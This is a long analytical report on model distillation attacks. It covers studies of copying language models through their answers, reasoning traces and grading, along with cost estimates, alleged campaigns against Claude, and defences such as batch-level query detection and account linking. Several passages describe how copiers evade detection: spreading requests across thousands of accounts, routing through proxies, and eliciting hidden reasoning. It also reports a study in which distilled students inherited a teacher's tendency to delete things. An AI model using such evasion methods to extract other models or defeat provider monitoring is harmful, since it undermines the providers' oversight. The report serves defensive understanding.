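Training on answers is better at producing accuracy than fidelity. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021) found students that predicted very differently from their teachers even when they had the capacity to match them perfectly. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites an experiment in which fidelity peaked at 93.4% even though the attacker had all the training data and settings. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that students that agreed more with their teacher also tended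 to gain more from it, though none agreed completely. For language models, however, Ramesh and colleagues found no significant correlation between how well a student did on maths problems and how often it agreed with its teacher.

### From copying style to copying ability

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers to test whether such cheap imitation had nearly closed the gap between free models and ChatGPT, as many people believed at the time. On tests of knowledge, coding and problem solving, the copies did no better than before the training, and sometimes worse. Crowd workers still rated about 70% of the best copy's outputs as equal to ChatGPT's or better. The copies had learned to write confident, well-organized answers, and the raters often missed the errors.

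The same study found that copying can work well on a narrow task, which puts specialized models at risk. The researchers started from ten trivia questions, had ChatGPT generate 6,000 similar ones with answers, and trained only on those. The copy improved greatly on trivia and approached ChatGPT's accuracy. Starting from a larger or better model helped more than adding imitation data. Copiers now have much stronger models to start from and can learn from models that write out their reasoning, so the 2023 result is a poor guide to what broad copying can achieve today.

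Allouah and colleagues trained a student model with 3 billion parameters on three commercial models' answers to about 5,000 maths problems per dataset. MATH is a harder set of competition problems.

| What the student trained on | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Questions and final answers | 3.4% | 11.3% |
| Reasoning from Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.8% | 12.1% |
| Reasoning from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.6% | 16.3% |
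| Reasoning from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.8% | 14.8% |

On the easier problems, training on the reasoning raised scores about 50 percentage points more than training on the answers alone. On the harder ones, the difference was between one and five points. Some of the GSM8K gain probably doesn't reflect new ability. The untrained student scored below 1%, which suggests that it was failing to present answers in the expected form, and a few thousand examples from any source would fix that.

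### Why reasoning is worth more than answers

A student model that trains only on a problem's final answer, say 24, has to learn to get from the question to that number in one step. This is hard for a small model, which can easily memorize the answer instead. A reasoning trace shows the intermediate steps, such as that 12 boxes of 8 pens make 96 and a quarter of 96 is 24. Each step is easy to learn and applies to other problems. The trace also gives the student a target for every word, perhaps several hundred in total, rather than the single target the answer provides.

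The order of the reasoning steps seems to matter more than whether they lead to the right answer. *Stepwise-Querying* cites earlier work in which student models still learned to reason from traces with wrong answers, while shuffling or deleting steps did more damage.

Providers have responded by hiding the full trace or replacing it with a summary, which reduces what a copier gains but doesn't eliminate it. In the tests by Allouah and colleagues, summaries were generally less useful to a copier than full traces but more useful than bare answers. *Stepwise-Querying* trained students of 7 and 8 billion parameters without any access to the teacher's own reasoning, and their scores still rose by 3.7 to 16.3 percentage points. *Conscious Data Contribution via Community-Driven Chain-of-Thought Distillation* (2025) found no consistent advantage for detailed traces over short or summarized ones,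 possibly because its tasks needed only a little reasoning. An owner therefore has reason to test summaries on the tasks that customers pay for before treating them as safe.

Distillation can make a model's answers more accurate but its reasoning worse. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) checked the individual reasoning steps of a medical model before and after distillation. On the 784 questions that both versions answered correctly, the share of wrong steps (leaving out unclear ones) rose from 22.1% to 37.5%. A copier who judges the copy by its final answers would miss this, and so would a customer who relied on its explanations.

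### Using the teacher as a grader

A copier can also have the teacher score the student's work. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. The student might write eight solutions to a problem and have the teacher score each one against a list of criteria. The student then learns from its own mistakes, which never appear in the teacher's answers. It can also learn solutions that the teacher didn't write, since the teacher only has to recognize a good one. A score is only a token or two long, so the copier pays mainly for the text that the teacher reads.

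Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how one of the campaigns against Claude, the company's language model, used it for grading. Grading requests are harder to recognize as copying than requests for reasoning, because many honest customers also use language models to grade text.

With enough of these judgments, the copier can train a separate reward model and stop paying for the teacher. A common method takes pairs of answers to a question q, where the teacher preferred a⁺ to a⁻, and trains a scoring function R to minimize

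loss = −ln σ(R(q, a⁺) − R(q, a⁻)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

If R gives the preferred answer 2 points and the other 1 point, the loss is 0.31. If R reverses the scores, the loss is 1.31, and training pushes them towards the teacher's order.

Sun, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *JUDGESTEALER*, measured how well a small model can learn to grade like a large one. The targets scored answers from 1 to 10. What the researchers call accuracy is agreement with the target, so it is fidelity in the sense used here. These are the results for a surrogate with 1.7 billion parameters on one of their two datasets:

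| Target | Same score | Within one point | Same choice between two answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 36.1% | 61.0% | 78.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45.0% | 67.0% | 81.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 35.3% | 64.0% | 85.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 54.0% | 73.3% | 87.0% |

The copies are unreliable on exact scores but fairly good at picking the better of two answers, which is what the formula above requires. About 300 queries to GPT-5.4 were enough for a copy to agree with it on more than 70% of those choices, and a limit on queries would not stop someone who needs so few.

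Sun and colleagues use an elaborate procedure to choose the most informative queries, but their results suggest that access to the target's reasoning matters more. When GPT-5.4 returned only its judgments, a surrogate trained on randomly chosen queries matched 56.3% of its choices on the other dataset, and the full method matched 77.1%. When GPT-5.4 also explained its scores, the figures were 85.2% and 87.7%. The two settings aren't perfectly comparable, because a judge that reasons first may also be more predictable. Still, an owner who sells grading has reason to be cautious about returning explanations with the scores.

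### Whether gains spread and safeguards survive

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports, from the company's own research, that distillation can improve a student model in areas that the copied exchanges barely mention, including biology and hacking. It also states that Claude's safeguards do not transfer to the copy. Both claims would make copying a more serious threat, but the report gives no figures for either, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in stricter treatment of copiers.

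The first claim is plausible for reasoning, since a student that learns to break a problem into steps can do so in any subject it already knows something about. It is much less plausible for facts, because the student can't learn a fact that no answer contained. The published evidence is mixed. Gudibande and colleagues found no improvement outside the areas their data covered, though they used chat logs and much weaker models. *MapSteal* (2026), which copied medical and cybersecurity knowledge from GPT-4.1 into a smaller model, reports that gains varied across other domains. An owner worried about a particular dangerous ability should test a copy for it directly, even if the questions used to train the copy were about something else.

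The second claim is right about some safeguards. Many are separate programs that screen requests and answers on the provider's servers, so training on the answers doesn't copy them. Refusing, however, is a habit trained into the model itself. A copier who asks only coding questions will collect few refusals and can delete those, but habits can pass to a student model without anyone intending it. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) found that students picked up a teacher's tendency to delete things. In one set-up they did so 35.5% of the time, against 1.2% without the distillation, though separate training runs ranged from 8.8% to 59.8%. If a bad habit can carry over, some caution might too. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote only that copies were "unlikely to retain" its safeguards, which fits the evidence better than the flat statement in September.

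### What a million exchanges cost

The price of the answers is simple to calculate:

cost = exchanges × tokens per answer × price per token

One million exchanges with 4,000 output tokens each come to 4 billion output tokens. At $15 per million output tokens, the answers cost $60,000. At $5 they cost $20,000, and at $75 they cost $300,000. These prices are assumptions for the model's owner to replace with its own, since list prices differ widely between models and change often. Prompts of 1,000 tokens each, at a fifth of the output price, would add 5%. If the copier throws away three out of four answers, a million usable ones cost four times as much.

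It is fairer to compare the $60,000 price of the answers with the cost of the later stages of training, in which a developer teaches a finished base model to reason and follow instructions, than with the whole training budget. If those stages cost $5 million, the answers cost 1.2% as much. The answers cost only 0.06% of an assumed total budget of $100 million, but that figure exaggerates the saving because the copier still needs a capable starting model, computers to train it on, and staff. Neither comparison suggests that the price will deter a company that trains its own models. Raising prices tenfold would increase the bill to only $600,000 and would drive away honest customers first.

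A narrow copy is cheaper still. At $15 per million tokens, 5,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each cost $75.

### What limits a copy

The student's size is one limit on how closely it can copy the target. Sun and colleagues tried students from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and found that larger ones generally agreed more with the target, although agreement on choices between two answers improved little beyond 4 billion. But a bigger student doesn't always gain more from copying. Ramesh and colleagues found that distillation improved maths results by 10.4% over ordinary fine-tuning for a model of half a billion parameters, but by only 0.2% for one of 7 billion. Their teachers had at most 14 billion parameters, so the largest student probably had little left to learn from them. A copier gains most from a teacher far ahead of its own models, so the leading developers are at the greatest risk.

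Gaps in the copier's questions also limit the student, which learns only about what the copier thought to ask. In *Let Them Steal*, Dai and Dong (2026) collected 1,500 true but useless topics for each of two fields, such as the ancient theory of bodily humours for medicine. Training a student on these topics did not measurably increase its agreement with GPT-4.1 on standard tests. Such topics can use up much of a small query budget, but they matter less to a copier who can send millions of queries.

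The last limit is that a student trained only on the teacher's answers gets no practice recovering from its own errors. In a long task, one early mistake can put it in a situation that none of the examples covered. Copiers therefore also need reinforcement learning, which requires tasks, a way to score attempts and computing power. They can get part of this from the teacher too. According to Anthropic, some copiers used Claude to generate tens of thousands of tasks for reinforcement learning.

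A model's owner can measure how easily the model can be copied by trying to copy it. The owner trains an openly available model on 1,000, 5,000 and 25,000 answers from its own API, and tests each version on the topics those answers cover and on others. It then repeats the exercise with answers from a free model. If the free model's answers produce the same improvement, restricting the API will protect very little. At the prices assumed above, 25,000 answers of 4,000 tokens each would cost an outsider $1,500.

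## What the known copying campaigns looked like

US developers have accused Chinese rivals of copying their language models since early 2025, starting with DeepSeek. Its R1 model came out that January and seemed to put it ahead of most American developers in reasoning. According to Just Security, a US website on law and security policy, Microsoft's researchers had seen people with alleged links to DeepSeek take large amounts of data through OpenAI's API as early as 2024. After R1 came out, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, a paper from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, says press reports suggested that OpenAI had found such evidence too.

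In early 2026, OpenAI wrote to a committee of the House of Representatives about the problem, and Google covered distillation in a report on threats to its AI services. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, wrote that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all blamed Chinese companies and that Anthropic had published the most detail. (Toner heads a research centre at Georgetown University and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023.)

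In its first disclosure, on 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of holding over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million of these and DeepSeek for only about 150,000, which is still 30 times the size of the datasets that Allouah and colleagues used to train their student model. In some requests, DeepSeek asked for harmless answers to questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thinks this was probably to teach DeepSeek's own model to avoid censored topics. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

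The White House took up the accusation in April. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, warned in a memo that copying lets foreign companies release models that seem to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

On 10 June, Anthropic wrote to two senators about Alibaba. It had counted over 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026). Constantin's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (2026) noted that Alibaba was the first big Chinese conglomerate Anthropic had accused.

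Two broader accusations followed in September. Anthropic named seven companies: Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Xiaomi, SenseTime and Zhipu, which calls itself Z.ai outside China. On 8 September, three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, named StepFun and five of the companies on Anthropic's list in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies wrote that distillation was the core of these six companies' development strategy and that the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

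### Which figures can be added

Most of the published counts come from Anthropic, and all of them are lower limits.

| Company | Disclosure | Period | Exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February | Not given | 150,000 |
| Moonshot | February | Not given | 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | February | Not given | 13 million |
| Alibaba | June letter | 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million |
| Alibaba | September | May to July | 151 million |
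| Moonshot | September | May to July | 23 million |
| DeepSeek | September | 14 days in July | 12.1 million |
| Zhipu | September | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | September | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 |

The two Alibaba figures can't be added together because both include 1 May to 5 June. The other rows cover different companies or months, so without the June letter, the table adds up to about 206 million exchanges. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, published in October 2026 by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a US think tank, gives a total of 44.8 million. That total counts nothing twice but includes only the February and June figures. The agencies' "millions" of exchanges can't be added to Anthropic's figures because both cover many of the same campaigns.

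If Anthropic's June count was complete, Alibaba more than tripled its traffic, from about 640,000 requests a day up to 5 June to at least 2.2 million a day from then until the end of July. If it was not, the later count includes earlier requests that Anthropic had at first missed.

The totals are a poor way to rank the companies because they cover periods of very different lengths. Moonshot's September total is almost twice DeepSeek's, but DeepSeek's daily rate was more than three times as high. The totals also don't measure how many training examples each company collected. Moonshot's traffic included requests from its own customers, and Anthropic says only that Moonshot saved "at least a portion" of the answers. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up text it had already collected.

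At the previous section's assumed price of $60,000 per million answers, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would have cost about $9 million. The real bill was probably lower, because campaigns often run partly on stolen accounts and because, according to the NSA, CISA and the FBI, the companies saved money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among developers.

### How a campaign is organized

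Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. A Chinese lab that wants Claude's answers therefore usually goes through a transfer station, a grey-market proxy that resells access. The proxy's operator opens thousands of accounts under false names, pays with fake or stolen cards, and adds API keys stolen from legitimate customers. One network that Anthropic described in February ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the labs' requests with those of unrelated customers. Labs also send requests through cloud companies and through aggregators, which offer models from many developers through one service and automatically hide details about the user.

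Spreading requests over many accounts can make each account look ordinary. Over ten days, Moonshot sent almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts, or fewer than six a day per account if it spread them evenly. Alibaba used each account far more heavily at its peak, sending nearly 3 million requests a day through just over 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account.

Banning accounts may not stop a campaign. Alibaba first used a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, hiding their origin behind home internet connections, disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards. When Anthropic banned them, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. The US agencies report that some companies have automated this step, so requests switch to another route as soon as one is blocked.

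A lab can also get Claude's answers without sending any requests itself. Some transfer stations save their customers' exchanges and sell them, usually without the knowledge of the people who wrote the prompts. Anthropic says SenseTime bought such transcripts. It also accuses MiniMax of setting up its own transfer station through a shell company that did not disclose the connection.

Moonshot and DeepSeek are also accused of secretly passing some of their customers' requests to Claude. The companies allegedly gave these customers Claude's answers under the name of a Chinese model and kept some of the exchanges for training. DeepSeek is said to have picked out users of certain coding tools. Real customers' questions are useful to a copier because they are varied, realistic and hard to invent, and they look like normal use.

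This kind of copying also exposes the copiers' customers. Anthropic says that one Moonshot user, probably linked to the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance footage of a single person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, and that a DeepSeek user's requests contained working passwords for a Russian government database. If these accounts are right, Moonshot and DeepSeek sent sensitive state data to an American company.

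Xiaomi did something similar with saved conversations. It replayed its customers' conversations with its own MiMo models through Claude, but did not show the customers Claude's answers. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi extended a free trial of one model partly to collect material, because most of the copying began as the trial was ending. This is a guess based on timing, and companies extend free trials for many other reasons.

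### How labs collected the reasoning

Several of the campaigns targeted Claude's reasoning traces, which can teach a student model far more than answers alone. Anthropic shows users only a summary of the trace, so the labs tried to get Claude either to write out its reasoning in its visible answer or to restate reasoning that Anthropic had hidden. One lab tested over 12,000 requests, each using a different approach. Most failed, but the lab built a larger campaign on those that worked.

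A single request for reasoning is not suspicious, since students and engineers often ask a model to show its working. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, makes the same point about all the common methods of collecting reasoning. In February, Anthropic wrote that the pattern of requests exposed the labs, which sent tens of thousands of similar prompts from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

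### What outsiders can check

Anthropic says it linked each of the February campaigns to a company "with high confidence", using IP addresses, request metadata (technical details attached to each request) and similarities in infrastructure. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own services. The links to individual people are the most convincing. Anthropic traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers, and metadata from Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff.

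A request's route is much weaker evidence, because transfer stations have many customers. Some accounts in Alibaba's second pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so an investigator who went by accounts alone could blame the wrong company. The case against MiniMax's shell company is weaker still. Anthropic infers the company's purpose from the fact that it sells access only to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, but a reseller might choose those models because customers in China can't buy them directly.

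Nobody outside Anthropic can test these conclusions. The company's September report gave web domains and a network address for a group of fake dating apps, but nothing comparable for the copying campaigns. Anthropic has some good reasons to withhold that evidence, because the logs contain other people's data and publishing the signs it looks for would help the labs evade detection. It also calls the accounts "fraudulent", but any account that hides a user in China breaks its rules, whether or not the user is training a model.

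The best evidence from outside the accusing companies is a Reuters review, which AsiaOne published in November as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). The review covered more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company filings, job advertisements and government documents. In one paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and using them to build 10,750 training examples for an Alibaba model. In another, Alibaba's own researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material for smaller Qwen models. The review also found companies developing software to automate the process.

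Chinese developers, including one of the accused companies, have openly trained models on American models' answers. The papers don't confirm the fake accounts or anything close to 151 million exchanges. They mostly describe small projects, and Reuters's examples involve OpenAI's models, not Claude.

The evidence linking the campaigns to the Chinese government is weaker than the evidence linking them to the companies. The three US agencies claim only that the government was probably aware of the campaigns, not that it ordered or paid for them. Awareness is easy to believe, since Anthropic had publicly accused three of the companies months earlier. Reuters found that official documents encourage distillation as a way to spread AI through industry, but do not tell companies to distil American models. Nothing published so far shows that Beijing directed the copying.

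### Problems with the US advisory's dates

The agencies' entry on DeepSeek lists 12 American models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which came out in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out at the end of September. Even if "mid-2025" includes August, DeepSeek could not have copied Sonnet 4.5 by then.

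The list fits the original V3 and R1 even less well. DeepSeek released them in December 2024 and January 2025, when at most three of the 12 models were available, all from OpenAI. The agencies may have meant later versions, since DeepSeek kept updating V3 through 2025. In that case the list does little to explain how R1 became good enough to make DeepSeek famous. The three older models are at least consistent with what Microsoft reportedly saw in 2024.

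The list for Moonshot has other mistakes. It includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI lets anyone download and use, and it counts one Google image model twice, once under its official name and once under its nickname, Nano Banana. These mistakes suggest that nobody checked the lists closely before publication, so readers should be wary of relying on any single entry. They don't show, however, that the campaigns never happened.

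The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of copied data. At the price assumed earlier, ten million copied answers would have added only $600,000. By copying them, DeepSeek would have avoided the much larger cost of developing a model that could produce such answers.

The most disputed case concerns Kimi K3, Moonshot's leading model. Chow (2026), in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, reported that Kratsios accused Moonshot on 22 July of copying Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful model. The agencies repeated the claim in September, saying that Moonshot had taken "significant" Fable data to train K3. In Shen (2026), *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, Moonshot employee Randy Xian replies that Fable went public on 1 July and K3 launched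 on 15 July, and jokes that the company must therefore have trained a frontier model in 15 days.

Xian is right that Moonshot could not have trained all of K3 in that time. But copied answers are mostly useful in the last stages of training, which can be short. Fable may also have been available earlier. AsiaOne reported in June that Anthropic disabled access to its Fable and Mythos models worldwide after the US government restricted them on 12 June, so some customers must have had access before then.

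Anthropic's report gives the claim little support. The only attempt to distill Fable it describes is Zhipu's. Zhipu wanted to copy the model's hacking skills, ran into its safeguards, and switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model. The report describes Moonshot copying Opus models. The government may have evidence that Anthropic left out, but the public has not seen it.

### What China and the accused companies have replied

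The companies have said very little. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to Chan's questions about the advisory (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*), and Alibaba did not immediately comment to Reuters on the June letter.

The Chinese government has been much more vocal. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, urged the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears" and credited China's progress to self-reliance. The commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in the state newspaper *Global Times*). Both replies defend distillation in general, which the US agencies also accept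 as legitimate, but don't address the stolen keys or the secretly forwarded requests.

Chinese officials may have been more flexible in private. US Commerce Department officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. One US official told Reuters that the regulators said they were open to acting where copying amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no firm commitment.

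The American companies have more trouble dismissing the charge of double standards. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries to train its models. It also faced a case over scraping content from Reddit. Lichtenberg (2026) observed in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* that US developers defend their own data collection as fair use while demanding action against companies that copy them. Several researchers whom Shen quotes add that copyright doesn't protect a model's output, so copying it may not be theft.

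The comparison between pirated books and copied answers is fair. In both cases, a developer took material for training that its owner had not agreed to provide. The comparison weakens Anthropic's claim to sympathy, but it has no bearing on whether the campaigns took place. It also doesn't excuse stolen payment cards and API keys, whose owners have nothing to do with the dispute.

Critics also point out that American companies build on Chinese models, a practice Hsiao (2026) described in July in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*. This comparison is weaker because those Chinese models are open, released for others to use, while Anthropic's terms forbid using Claude to train competing models without permission.

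Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the outcome. It competes with the companies it accuses, and it used the February disclosure to argue for limits on chip exports to China. It argued that if Chinese labs depend on copied answers, their success doesn't show that the limits have failed, and that copying on this scale itself requires advanced chips. Almost any Chinese success could be used this way to justify tighter controls, so the argument needs better evidence than Anthropic's word. However, Anthropic gains nothing with its customers by admitting that a competitor held 151 million exchanges with its model in three months, and a company inventing a campaign would probably have claimed to have stopped it sooner.

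### How much of China's progress comes from copying

The US agencies take the strongest position, calling distillation the "critical core" of the six companies' work. A US official told Reuters that it was the main reason Chinese models had caught up. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers disagreed, saying that engineering, algorithms, data and model design mattered too. In April, Toner had found strong evidence of copying but thought it unlikely to be the main cause of Chinese progress, since a copier still has to do the rest of the training itself. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai go further and see the accusation as a sign of American unease about China's open models.

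SCSP compares the best American and Chinese models using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from more than 50 benchmarks. The gap shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, when R1 came out, then grew to about 9 by November 2025. In a later comparison, Claude Fable 5 scored 163 and Kimi K3 scored 158. SCSP warns that these figures can't show how much of China's progress came from copying and how much from its own engineering.

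Chinese models did most of their catching up with American ones before January 2025, and the earliest copying campaigns that the US agencies describe date from late 2024. Unless there was a lot of earlier copying that nobody has reported, something else must explain most of the catching up. The gap then widened during 2025, when the agencies say that Moonshot, Alibaba and MiniMax were also copying American models, though it might have widened further without the copying.

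Copying could still matter a great deal from now on. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that each new American model that Chinese developers distil gives them gains they can keep, just as AI is beginning to speed up AI research. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) ask what would happen to the gap between Chinese and American models if American developers slowed down. They count distillation, smuggled chips and espionage among the sources of Chinese progress that depend on the United States, and think distillation deserves particular attention because it may be both significant and fixable. The Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers saw the same dependence as a danger for China, warning that developers who rely too heavily on distillation would be left waiting for others' breakthroughs.

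Anthropic could help settle the argument by training one of the accused companies' models on a sample of the exchanges they collected and measuring the improvement. It has the exchanges, and several of the companies publish their models' weights. Anthropic says its own research has found significant gains from fewer exchanges than the companies collected, but it has not published the results.

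## Detecting copying, spoiling it and proving it afterwards

A model's owner can look for copying as questions arrive, make the answers less useful to a copier, or search a finished rival model for traces of those answers. Researchers have proposed many defences of each kind, but they have usually tested each one on its own. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, October 2026) tested ten of them under the same conditions, and most did badly.

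### What copiers achieve without a defence

Liu, Zhao and colleagues first compared six ways of copying Llama 3.3, an openly available model with 70 billion parameters. Every copy started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 that could already follow instructions. Each attacker could send the target model 1,000 queries and saw only the text of its replies.

- SeqKD trains the student on the target's answers, with no further steps.
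- SODA starts from the SeqKD copy and trains it to prefer the target's answers to its own.
- LoRD has the student write two answers to each question and trains it on comparisons between those and the target's answer.
- GAD trains a second model to tell the target's answers from the student's, and trains the student to fool it.
- Model Leeching puts its questions into fixed templates and keeps only the short answer from each reply.
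- QEDKS starts from three questions and generates the rest, half from templates and half as follow-ups to earlier answers.

The first four draw on a shared pool of questions, four-fifths of which are real users' chat prompts. The table's first six columns show the percentage of correct answers on tests of science (ARC), common sense (HellaSwag and WinoGrande), academic knowledge (MMLU), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) and school maths (GSM8K). Fidelity is how similar the copy's answers are to the target's, where 1 means identical and 0 is typical of unrelated English texts. Repetition is the share of four-word sequences that repeat earlier ones in the same answer.

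| Method | ARC | HellaSwag | MMLU | TruthfulQA | WinoGrande | GSM8K | Average | Fidelity | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 51.9 | 72.2 | 58.6 | 31.8 | 67.3 | 84.8 | 61.1 | 0.337 | 12.4% |
| SODA | 52.0 | 72.1 | 58.5 | 32.2 | 66.9 | 85.1 | 61.1 | 0.338 | 12.2% |
| LoRD | 49.2 | 66.4 | 46.4 | 33.4 | 64.6 | 84.5 | 57.4 | 0.289 | 18.8% |
| GAD | 48.4 | 70.8 | 35.1 | 26.2 | 68.3 | 86.1 | 55.8 | 0.148 | 56.3% |
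| Model Leeching | 56.0 | 72.2 | 63.4 | 32.0 | 65.4 | 77.5 | 61.1 | 0.073 | 5.5% |
| QEDKS | 50.3 | 66.8 | 58.5 | 33.9 | 61.0 | 84.1 | 59.1 | 0.349 | 11.9% |

The simplest copying method did as well as any other on average accuracy, so a copier doesn't need a sophisticated one. Model Leeching was as accurate as the simplest method but produced text very little like the target's, because it kept only the short answers.

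The table lacks an important figure, the student's score before any copying. SeqKD averaged 60.7% with 100 queries, 61.1% with 1,000 and 60.5% with 10,000. If the student were learning much from the target, a hundred times as much data should have raised its score, so most of that 61% probably reflects ability it already had. No defence can remove that ability, which makes small effects in the later tests hard to interpret.

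### Looking for unusual questions

The earliest sign of copying is in the queries sent to the model. PRADA, a detector from 2019, measures how far each new query is from the nearest earlier one. In legitimate traffic, these distances roughly follow a bell curve, and artificial queries tend to distort it. SEAT, from 2021, detects accounts that send too many near-duplicate queries. Both were designed for image classifiers, where attackers often send many slightly altered versions of one picture.

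The original versions of PRADA and SEAT don't work on text. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) found that PRADA flagged 49.0% of copiers and 51.6% of honest users, while SEAT flagged 15.0% of copiers and 14.3% of honest users.

Their own detector ignores individual queries and asks whether a whole batch looks like normal traffic. It converts each query into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then uses a formula to turn the distance between any two queries into a similarity between 0 and 1. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares a new batch X with a batch Y of past honest queries:

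MMD² = average similarity within X + average similarity within Y − 2 × average similarity between X and Y

If both batches come from the same kind of traffic, the three averages are about equal, say 0.4, and the result is 0.4 + 0.4 − 0.8 = 0. If X instead consists of medical exam questions, which resemble each other (0.6) more than they resemble ordinary traffic (0.3), the result is 0.6 + 0.4 − 0.6 = 0.4. The owner can set the alarm threshold without any examples of copying, by computing the result for many pairs of honest batches and choosing the value that 95% of those results stay below.

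With batches of 1,500 queries, the detector caught every batch that came entirely from a copier and falsely flagged 0.3% of honest ones. It caught 93.7% of batches when a tenth of the queries came from copiers, and 59.0% when a twentieth did. Copiers could lower the detection rate for batches with a twentieth by choosing queries closer to normal traffic. In one test, that rate fell from 84% to 70%, but the copy's accuracy also fell, from 76.4% to 67.4%.

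The method depends on honest traffic for comparison. When the researchers let copiers' queries make up 5% of the reference data, the detector flagged 62.7% of honest batches. Providers that discovered campaigns months after the copying began can't assume their old logs are free of copiers' queries.

The October benchmark exposed a more basic weakness, which is that the detectors often missed copying altogether. Liu, Zhao and colleagues gave all three detectors 20 batches of queries from SeqKD and 20 from QEDKS. PRADA and SEAT each caught one SeqKD batch, and MMD caught none. MMD and SEAT caught every QEDKS batch, but PRADA caught none. PRADA's 25% false alarm rate came from one false alarm in only four batches.

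These batches had just 50 queries, which made copying harder to detect. Larger batches might not have helped, though, because SeqKD's questions were mostly real people's prompts. If a copier's questions come from the same distribution as everyone else's, the expected discrepancy is zero at any batch size. A company that secretly forwards its own customers' requests, as Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly did, would be very hard to catch this way.

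### Linking accounts

The next source of evidence is the accounts. A daily limit on each one is a weak defence. At its peak, Alibaba made about 3 million exchanges a day through about 3,500 accounts, or roughly 860 each, which an honest developer's program can easily send. A limit of 1,000 a day would have stopped none of those accounts. With a limit of 100, Alibaba would have needed 30,000 accounts, not many more than Anthropic attributed to it in June. Moonshot averaged fewer than six requests a day per account, which is below any limit that customers would tolerate.

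Spreading requests across accounts also weakens tests that analyze the questions. An account that sends 860 queries a day fills a batch of 1,500 in under two days, but one that sends six a day takes 250 days. Pooling the whole service's traffic doesn't solve this. If the service handles 300 million requests a day, a campaign of 3 million is only 1% of one day's traffic, well below the share that MMD detects reliably.

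The provider therefore has to find accounts that belong together and test their combined traffic. It can look for three kinds of link:

- Payment: the same card, billing address or block of virtual card numbers appears on many accounts.
- Network: accounts with different names use the same addresses, or move together to new ones after a ban.
- Timing: accounts start, pause and switch models within minutes of one another, or one takes over just as another reaches its limit.

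The NSA, CISA and FBI also recommend watching for heavy use relative to the price of a subscription, new accounts that run at their maximum from the start, and traffic on the scale of a large company. They want model providers, cloud companies and resellers to compare records, since each may see only a small part of the activity of a copier who uses all three.

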